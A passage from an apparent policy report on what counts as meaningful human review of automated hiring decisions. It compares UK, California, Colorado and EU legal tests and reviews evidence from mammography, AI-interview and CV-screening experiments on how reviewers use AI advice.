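The manager's decisions on the red candidates fail all the tests, though for different reasons. Under the UK test, she did not meaningfully consider whether the rating was right. Under the California test, she had the training and authority but did no analysis. Under the Colorado test, she saw a score, followed it, and has no other information to point to.

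The standards give different results for the amber candidate whose application she read before rejecting it. A UK or California regulator would be satisfied if she read it carefully. Under Colorado's Standard 1, the employer would have to show that her judgement was independent of a colour she had already seen, which is hard to prove. An amber rating is compatible with either result, so the presumption would probably apply. Under Standard 2, her reading would count. Under the rules Colorado adopted, the answer depends largely on records. If she made no note of what she read, the employer may be unable to rebut the presumption even though the review was real.

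Colorado's rules are not always the strictest. Software might reject an applicant for answering "no" to a question about a required qualification. California's agency said its rules apply to search-term software if a business uses it to make a significant decision with no human involved, and the same reasoning should cover this question. The answer is probably the same in the UK, because nobody considered the applicant, even though a person chose the question in advance. But the ICO acknowledges, with little explanation, that employers may use algorithms to filter on predetermined criteria. Under Colorado's October draft, the employer may be able to rely on the cut-off to escape the law. Crenshaw wanted to exclude such filters altogether, arguing that they involve no discretion.

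The rules also differ by state. California's apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, while Colorado's have no size limit and include nonprofits. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a California employer need not offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. The red candidates could therefore be covered by California's rules and still have no right to appeal to a person.

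### When the score is itself the decision

The EU's Court of Justice approached the problem differently in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information about her. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret, and said its customers made the decisions.

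The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender would have to give her an explanation it didn't have, and the agency that had the explanation would not have to give it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

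If courts apply the SCHUFA ruling to hiring, the company that supplies a fit score could be making automated decisions about people it has never dealt with. The red candidates are the clearest case, because nearly all of them are rejected. But a court might well hold the employer responsible instead, because employers often set the weights in their own tools, whereas the lender had no part in SCHUFA's scoring. The ruling also gives no figure for how much reliance is "strong". UK courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

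A regulator could estimate reliance from how often the outcome matches the score. Crenshaw argues that similar reasoning in Colorado's October draft "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer might independently reach the same conclusion as the tool, and the draft's presumption would then penalise the employer for having an accurate tool.

This is a fair point about a single applicant, but it is much weaker for a whole campaign. In the research that Campion reviewed, these tools' scores correlated with trained raters' scores at around 0.60. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an independent rater would put about 30 of every 100 applicants from the tool's bottom half in their own top half. A manager who rejects thousands of low-scoring applicants and never disagrees with the tool is therefore very unlikely to be judging them independently. But she might be applying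 a stricter standard than the tool or have only a few places to fill, so a regulator should treat perfect agreement as a reason to ask for the review records, not as proof that she didn't judge independently.

### The objection from cost and volume

Businesses say they can't afford to review everyone. Some asked California's agency to clarify how it would evaluate human involvement at firms with few staff. Others proposed that a reviewer need only be equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without having to review each result. The agency rejected that change. In Colorado, Crenshaw complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, and asked for at least twelve months to prepare.

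The ICO replies that UK law does not force employers to review every application. They can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision on each candidate or let the software decide and apply the legal safeguards, which include telling applicants and letting them contest the result with a person. The 2025 reform made the second option much easier by turning, in the ICO's words, "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

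Having a person review rejections only on request could take much less time than having one read every application. Giving 10,000 applications five minutes each takes 833 hours. If software rejects 9,000 people, one in twenty of them asks for a person to look again, and each review takes twenty minutes, the reviews take 150 hours, plus the time needed to tell everyone about the right to ask.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the law demands the impossible. It helps applicants less, because no person would read the applications of most of those 9,000 people, including many who would have done the job well. The ICO's impact assessment reports that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, so an employer may still be tempted to pretend that a manager decided, even where admitting to automation would be legal and easy. However, the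 ICO's research also found that people were generally comfortable with software filtering CVs, which is somewhat encouraging for employers who are honest about using it.

Employers in the EU have less freedom than British ones. The EU's GDPR still prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A German employer that can't review every applicant would have to fit its screening into one of these exceptions, so it has more reason than a British employer to insist that a person decided.

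### Wording for a hiring routine

A regulator writing a hiring routine could combine the better parts of these tests. The definition should apply to each applicant at each stage, as the ICO's does. The regulator could also adopt California's requirement to analyse other relevant information, because a reviewer who sees only a score has no basis for disagreeing with it. Colorado's main contribution is to make the employer prove that the review happened, since an applicant cannot know who opened her file.

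A rejection would count as a human decision only if someone with authority to change it had examined the application itself before the rejection went out, and the employer could show this. All other rejections would count as automated. This standard is stricter than any of the laws in one respect, because a real review without a record would not qualify. Keeping the record takes a reviewer a few seconds.

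There is no evidence yet that a stricter definition leads reviewers to catch more errors, and the rules in California and Colorado have not taken effect. Regulators can, however, make the exemption less valuable by requiring employers to tell every applicant that software scored the application, regardless of who made the decision. Employers could do this with one sentence in an email. The main duties in the EU's AI Act already don't depend on who decided, because a recruitment tool that profiles applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV.

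## Dividing the work between the person and the system

The legal tests in Britain and the United States depend on whether a person really considered an applicant. They don't cover which applicants a person should consider when an employer can't read every application carefully. A routine has to specify this by dividing the work between the software and the reviewer.

### Four ways to divide the work

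| Division | What the system does | What the person does | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | Gives a score or recommendation | Decides every case | A manager reads each application alongside its fit score |
| Sorting | Scores every case | Reviews the cases in a chosen band of scores | A recruiter reads the applications just below the pass mark |
| One stage by the system | Carries out a whole stage | Decides, using the result | Software interviews the applicant and a recruiter decides |
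| Sampling | Decides every case | Checks some decisions | A recruiter reads one in twenty rejections |

Employers can mix these arrangements, sometimes without noticing. The manager whose candidates were rated red, amber or green was supposed to decide every case herself, with the system's advice. In practice her work was sorted by colour, and she spent almost no time on the red applications.

Random sampling is mainly useful for estimating what share of the tool's rejections are wrong, which an employer can't learn from complaints. It corrects few errors, since a recruiter who reads one in twenty rejections never sees 95% of the wrong ones.

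### When a review is worth its cost

A review can correct a wrong recommendation, but it can also spoil a right one, and it always takes time. It is worth its cost when

*p* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *s* × *R* + *T*

- *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation. Over many cases, this is the catch rate.
- *s* is the chance that the reviewer changes a right recommendation to a wrong one.
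- *W* is the cost of the error if a wrong recommendation stands.
- *R* is the cost of the error that the reviewer makes by spoiling a right one.
- *T* is the cost of the reviewer's time.

The left side is the average harm that a review prevents, and the right side is the average harm it causes plus the time it takes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use a more general version in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. For each case, they compare the AI alone, the person alone and the person with the AI's advice, and choose the option with the lowest total of expected harm from errors and human time.

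In a hypothetical example, one in five of a system's recommendations to reject an applicant is wrong. A human reviewer corrects half of the wrong recommendations but wrongly overturns a tenth of the right ones. Losing a good applicant costs £200, interviewing an unsuitable one costs £50, and each five-minute review costs £2.50 in recruiter time. On average, a review then prevents £20 of harm and costs £4 in needless interviews and £2.50 in time.

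If only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, the same review would prevent £1 of harm and cause almost £5. More review can therefore make outcomes worse, even before counting the recruiter's pay.

The result also depends on whose losses count. An employer might value the loss of a good applicant at only £20, because another will usually fill the place. The original review would then cost £6.50 to prevent £2 of harm, so the employer would sensibly skip it. A regulator that wants applicants' losses to count must either set its own figure for a false rejection or require the review.

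When the tool recommends inviting someone, the costs of the two errors are swapped. With the original figures, a review would save £5 in needless interviews but cause £16 of harm by turning good applicants away. A manager may need to study the green candidates and only glance at the red ones to choose whom to hire, but this is a poor way to correct the tool's errors.

The rule favours reviewing cases where an error is likely. These are usually the ones closest to the threshold, which is the argument for reviewing a band of scores around it. That argument is weaker in hiring because the scores predict performance only loosely. Suppose again that a tool passes the top-scoring half of applicants, and that its scores correlate with later performance at 0.40. An applicant just below the pass mark has about a 50% chance of being in the better half of performers. One standard deviation below the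 mark, where about five in six applicants score higher, the chance is still 33%. Two standard deviations below, it is 19%.

A recruiter who read the half of the rejected applications nearest the pass mark would see about 60% of the wrongly rejected applicants, slightly more than the 50% she would see by reading the same number at random. But only the random sample would let her estimate the error rate across all rejections, so an employer could reasonably split its reading time between the two methods.

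### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast-cancer screening provides the clearest case of a fixed division of work tested on outcomes. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could select which mammograms needed the second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

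In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10 (7.2% of the total). Readers could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were told to switch these marks on only at the end of their reading. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra-high risk, and readers were supposed to recall the women concerned for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

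The readers were willing to disagree with the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra-high risk.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports results on interval cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

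| Outcome | AI-supported | Double reading | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes (p = 0.0021) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.031) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% | No (p = 0.084) |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% | No (p = 0.92) |
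| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | No test reported; 44.2% fewer |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and its aim was to show that AI-supported reading would not raise this rate by 20% or more. It met that aim, with a rate 12% lower in the AI group and a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in missed cancers, but it doesn't establish a decrease.

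The two significant results also need careful interpretation. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of these extra cancers would presumably have appeared at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the number of low-grade, non-invasive cancers did not rise. These findings are encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show whether earlier detection helps the women.

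The trial tested the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, so their separate effects can't be determined from its results. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make readers more alert on high-risk examinations and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The workload figure is based on the number of readings, not the time they took. All the sites were in one region and used the same software supplier and make of mammography machine. The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial.

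Other programmes have divided the work differently. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The review advises against averaging such trials because they were designed to answer different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. That study did not assign women at random, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI, but its result is in the same direction.

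In the MASAI trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest risk scores. The trial supports dropping the second reader for low-risk cases, but an employer can't cite it to justify rejecting low-scoring applications that nobody has read.

### AI interviews followed by human decisions

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested what happens when software carries out one stage of hiring, the interview. The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company in the Teleperformance group, and covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, 67,056 applications were eligible and entered the random draw, and 53,660 of these were assigned directly to either a human or an AI interviewer. The remaining applicants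 could choose, and 78% of those offered the choice picked the AI.

The AI was a voice agent that told applicants it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Every applicant then took a test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test result and decided whether to make an offer.

AI interviews led to offers for 9.73% of applicants, compared with 8.70% for interviews by a person, although recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. All three differences were statistically significant. Most of the rise in job starts came from the additional offers, but among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were still 6% more likely to start. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian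 and Henkel 2026), a later version of the study, reports that the people hired were no less productive.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to better information, since the AI covered more of the required topics and followed a more consistent structure. Another possible explanation is that recruiters in the human group reviewed only interviews they had conducted themselves, and may have been stricter about those. Recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants higher scores, mostly by moving people from low to medium. But if the higher scores had reflected only leniency, the additional hires should have left sooner or performed worse, and they did not.

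The arrangement had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. This is probably because recruiters who conduct an interview themselves already know what the applicant said. Employers that use software to conduct interviews should allow time for the longer reviews, or recruiters will be tempted to skip the review.

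The University of Chicago, Google's cloud research programme and a Swiss foundation supported the work. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist and renewed a research partnership with the company. These ties are a reason to replicate the study at another company, but the random assignment and advance registration make the result hard to dismiss.

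Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied how recruiters use the report from an AI interview. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the four authors. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only the CV and a score calculated from it, while others also saw the interview report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. The manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

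That difference is only just statistically significant. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications, produced a similar gap of 20 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant. The report seems to help recruiters choose, but Aka and colleagues note that they seldom open the interview recording or transcript. Without checking these, recruiters cannot tell when the report misdescribes an interview.

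### AI scores compared with recruiters' scores

People judged every interview in the PSG experiment. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a Monash University working paper, compares human judgement with an AI's. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States, received 3,296 applications, and randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters separately scored 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool used only the transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. The Australian Research Council funded the work. A large interview platform, which the paper doesn't name, hosted the interviews and supplied the AI scores.

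A year later the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was about 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. The same difference in recruiters' scores went with an increase of about 4 points. When the researchers put both scores into one calculation, the AI scores kept nearly all their predictive value, while the recruiters' scores lost most of theirs.

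The figures in Avery and colleagues' study support a more cautious reading than their conclusion that the AI predicts success "substantially better" than recruiters. The AI's advantage was significant only at the 10% level for finding a new job and for moving from unemployment into work. It was much clearer for holding a senior job title, but the researchers had not registered that outcome in advance, and some applicants may have been senior already. The AI scores also explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, so the AI was a weak predictor of that outcome despite being twice as good as the recruiters.

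Knowing the recruiters' weaknesses helps in planning a review. Their score for the first answer largely determined their scores for the rest, and their scores became less predictive later in the day. The choice of scorer also changed which candidates ranked in the top quarter. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's, and under-represented racial minorities made up 30% of the recruiters' and 37% of the AI's.

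Nobody in the study saw the AI's score before judging an interview, so the study doesn't test any form of human review. But adding the recruiters' scores to the AI's barely improved the prediction, which casts doubt on one design, in which a recruiter scores the same interview again and the employer averages the two scores. Under the cost rule, such a reviewer may spoil about as many recommendations as she corrects.

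### When advice on every case does not help

Agarwal and colleagues tested the most familiar division, in which a person decides every case with the system's advice. They recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

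The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

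Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had analyzed the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the AI both respond to the same shadow on the lung, the AI's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

The researchers then used the experimental data to calculate what would happen if the AI's prediction determined who handled each case. For most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction. Showing the radiologist the prediction was seldom best. No hospital has tried dividing cases this way, and the radiologists in the experiment were reading old cases, with no patient waiting. The Sloan Foundation, MIT and a health research initiative at J-PAL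 paid for the study.

MASAI seems to contradict this, because its radiologists saw AI scores and found more cancers, but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. MASAI's radiologists used the software for months and learned what happened to the women they recalled. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 participants and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think this increase may reflect learning, though it could be chance. MASAI also used the scores to direct a second radiologist to the riskiest cases, which is closer to what Agarwal and colleagues recommend than to giving advice on every case.

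The hiring experiments suggest a further condition, which is that the system should give people information they don't already have. Recruiters chose better when Aka and colleagues gave them information that was not in the CV. In the X-ray study, the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, improved the radiologists' accuracy, while the AI's reading of the same image did not. A fit score calculated from a CV is similar to the AI's reading of the X-ray, because the recruiter already has the CV. She may gain little from the score, and a regulator should ask for evidence before assuming that scores help her decide.

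### From medicine to hiring

The mammography trial's method is well suited to hiring. An employer or regulator can randomly assign applicants to two complete routines and compare the results, as Jabarian and Henkel did with interviews. The principle of spending reviewers' time where errors are likely and serious also applies. The trial's figures do not apply to hiring, since they depend on the accuracy of the software and on how the mammogram readers use it.

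The most important difference is still that a missed cancer is usually discovered later, while an employer seldom learns that it wrongly rejected an applicant. The researchers could use Sweden's cancer registry to count interval cancers in both groups and check that halving the readings had not led to many more. If an employer halved its reading of applications and began to lose twice as many good applicants, its own figures might not change.

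Employers also have a limited number of places, so inviting one applicant often means leaving out another, whereas a clinic can recall one woman for tests and still recall others. An employer should therefore compare an applicant reinstated by a reviewer with the person who loses the place. The gain from reinstating the applicant may be smaller than the cost rule implies.

The routine also affects whether applicants take part. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part in MASAI. In the study by Avery and colleagues, 40% of applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, while 68% of those offered a live online interview took part. In the group with no interview, 85% clicked a link to say that they were still interested. Recorded interviews put off well-qualified applicants too, and women slightly more than men. About 75% of the people Aka and colleagues invited to an AI interview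 never finished it. The cost rule omits applicants who drop out, because they never receive a recommendation, so an employer comparing two divisions of work should count them separately.

Following applicants' later careers, as Avery and colleagues did, is the closest hiring comes to a cancer registry, because it includes people an employer would have rejected. A regulator could commission such a study across many employers. The results would still be a rough guide, since someone who gets a good job elsewhere might have done badly in the job they applied for, and a fifth of the applicants in the Monash study could not be found.

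## The order of judgement and what the reviewer sees

A routine has to specify which applications a person reads, and then what she sees while reading them and when. She usually sees the software's output first. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes this order at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a recruiter who picks a vacancy gets a list of recommended candidates before she searches for any herself.

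Public authorities tend to use the same order. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that show an official an assessment and two buttons, one to confirm it and one to modify it. The official never has to state her own view. In Catalonia, officials using a prison risk tool called RisCanvi disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

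### When the recommendation is simply shown

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested this order on CV screening, using simulated recommendations with a racial bias. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform, and 528 provided usable data. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for the next stage. Two candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth clearly lacked the qualifications. All were men, and their names and club memberships indicated their race. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as computer systems analyst, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

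Participants screened one set of CVs without AI, then three more sets, in random order, with recommendations that were unbiased, moderately biased or severely biased. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate version copied the preferences that three real language models had shown on similar CVs, or reversed them. The researchers dropped scenarios in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, along with some affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 of the 2,300 scenarios.

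Choosing three of the four qualified candidates meant favouring one group. The table gives the predicted probability that a participant favoured the white candidates.

| Recommendations shown | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Unbiased | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
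| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The moderate figures are the most relevant to real tools. For high-status jobs, the simulated system favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

These large effects don't show that the participants chose worse candidates. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so using the tool to break a tie didn't lower the quality of the selection. Anyone who accepted both recommended candidates in a severe round and added a third also automatically favoured the recommended candidates' group. An employer that broke thousands of ties this way would still be discriminating. However, we can't tell from the experiment how often people follow a tool when the CV shows that it is wrong.

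Participants also had little chance to notice a pattern, because each saw only three sets of recommendations. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Wilson and colleagues report that an earlier hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, found that people relied less on the recommendations when they noticed the bias. But when a tool recommended only one race for high-status jobs, Wilson's participants still followed it about nine times in ten, so few can have noticed or objected.

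The participants were not professional recruiters, though those with hiring experience behaved much like the rest. Professional recruiters may not do better. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, recruiters said they trusted a human expert more than an algorithm, but they relied on the algorithm's recommendation even when it was inconsistent.

The most important limit for a standards body is that Wilson and colleagues did not test any other order. The round without AI always came first and used different CVs, so nobody judged a set of candidates and then saw recommendations about the same people. The experiment is good evidence that simply showing a biased recommendation is risky, but it doesn't identify a safer way to show it.

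The study includes one possible remedy. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words about status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

This evidence is too weak for a regulator to write such a test into a routine. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but no comparison between two particular groups was significant. The shift favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, while for low-status jobs it meant choosing fewer Asian candidates. The evidence also does not show that the test helped people resist the AI in particular.

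### When the advice is wrong and the CV shows it

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five CV-screening experiments in which following incorrect advice reduced the quality of decisions. The 1,403 participants checked two-page CVs against a list of criteria for a quality manager's job. Half of the applicants met the criteria, and 75% of the advice was correct.

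In one experiment, 242 human-resources employees had 45 seconds to judge each CV. Without advice, they judged 68% of applicants correctly. With advice, they judged 71% correctly when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. On average, advice neither helped nor harmed them, though they would have scored 75% by always following it. Whether they thought the advice came from software or a colleague made no significant difference.

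Cecil and colleagues chose at random which CVs received wrong advice, so their results can be used to compare showing advice with hiding it. Suppose, as in the earlier cost example, that losing a good applicant costs £200 and a needless interview costs £50. The table applies the HR employees' accuracy to a tool whose recommendations to reject are wrong a quarter of the time.

| | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
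|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 56% | 68% |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 29% | 32% |
| Average net benefit of a review, before the reviewer's time | £17 | £22 |

Hiding the advice is worth about £5 more per review than showing it, because reviewers catch more wrongful rejections. But if both kinds of error cost £50, either kind of review loses a little under £4, and the employer would do better to follow the tool. The case for hiding advice therefore depends on treating a wrongful rejection as the more serious error.

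The £5 is probably too generous. Real tools are more likely to be wrong about confusing CVs, which reviewers also find difficult, so reviewers who could not see the advice would catch fewer than 68% of the errors. The calculation also assumes that the employees were equally accurate on suitable and unsuitable applicants.

### Designs a standard can prescribe

Hiding the output completely is only one option. A standard could prescribe any of these, and some of them can be combined:

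| Design | What the reviewer does and sees |
|---|---|
| Judge first | Records a decision, then sees the output and may revise the decision |
| Show on disagreement | Records a decision and sees the output only if it differs |
| Hide the score | Sees the evidence that the system extracted, such as qualifications, but no score |
| Delay | Waits for a fixed time before the output appears |
| Reason first | Writes a reason before the output appears |
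| Explanation | Sees the output with the words or criteria behind it |
| Confidence figure | Sees the output with an estimate of how likely it is to be right |

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make a person think before accepting an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgement.

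*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. It analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

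When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time. Forcing designs reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing designs recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without, compared with 42% for people who had no AI. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same criticism, that forcing also reduces reliance on correct predictions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, which gives a regulator no reason to prefer a 30-second wait, which would add 83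 hours to the review of 10,000 applications.

Users' dislike of cognitive forcing seems to be a smaller problem than its reputation suggests. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes a trade-off between reducing over-reliance and frustrating users. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were not significantly less willing to use the system frequently. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A recruiter who must use such a system all day may be less patient than someone who used it for 15 minutes.

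### Explanations and confidence figures

Providers often offer explanations as the remedy for blind trust, but the evidence for them was already mixed by 2024. That year, Vaccaro and colleagues published a systematic review and meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments. They found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026).

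The CV experiments had the same result for hiring. Cecil and colleagues first tried heatmaps, which coloured the words that most affected the system's advice. These did not help people recognise wrong advice, even without a time limit. Simple red and green bars showing whether the applicant met each criterion did not help either, and they made people who received wrong advice more confident than people who received no advice. In one heatmap experiment, the group with explanations outperformed the group without advice, by 74% to 71%, but this did not recur in the other two experiments on explanations.

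Explanations can help when they make a recommendation easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking took less effort than doing the task alone. In hiring, if the system found no driving licence and linked to the relevant line of the CV, a reviewer could check that in seconds. A bar giving an applicant 62% for adaptability would leave the reviewer to do nearly all the work of assessing adaptability.

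Shortening explanations to make people think harder has had limited success. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. People relied less on wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better.

Confidence figures have had mixed results too. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which confidence figures helped people adjust their trust in the system. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding "The AI is X % confident" to uncertain suggestions made no significant difference. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probabilities and became less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Employers also can't easily check whether "80% confident" means right four times in five, because they seldom learn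 which rejections were wrong.

A reviewer could instead see the evidence without a score. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that most forcing designs don't go this far, because even when they withhold the recommendation, they still explain the machine's decision. A list of an applicant's qualifications is fairly neutral, but one headed "gaps in experience" amounts to a recommendation, and a rule that hides only the score would still allow it.

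### Warnings, pauses and written reasons

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested simpler measures on a hiring dashboard. They told some participants that the system could make errors and reminded others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led participants to check the applicants' details more thoroughly, but the reminder about responsibility did not, which is discouraging for employers that rely on a signed declaration from each manager.

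Participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but this is only a correlation, since conscientious people may both check more and choose better. Vicente and Matute point out that research has not clearly shown that such warnings keep wrong advice from making decisions worse.

The third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also suggests that warnings are not enough. People classified pictures of tissue samples for an invented disease, with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. They misclassified 35% of those samples without a warning and 32% with one. People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4%.

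The warning seems to have had more effect later, when everyone worked without the AI. People who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of that kind of sample, while those who had been warned misclassified 15% and those who had never used the AI misclassified 6%. Similarly, a recruiter who has seen a tool's scores for months may have learned to favour the kinds of applicants it scores highly. Even if a new routine hides the next applicant's score, her first judgement may then be less independent than it looks.

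Reviewers may learn more from seeing a tool fail than from reading that it can. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters working with low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters drove this effect. The finding is a reason to include visible mistakes by the tool in reviewers' training. Kupfer and colleagues cite process-control experiments in which people who had experienced errors during training relied less on the system afterwards.

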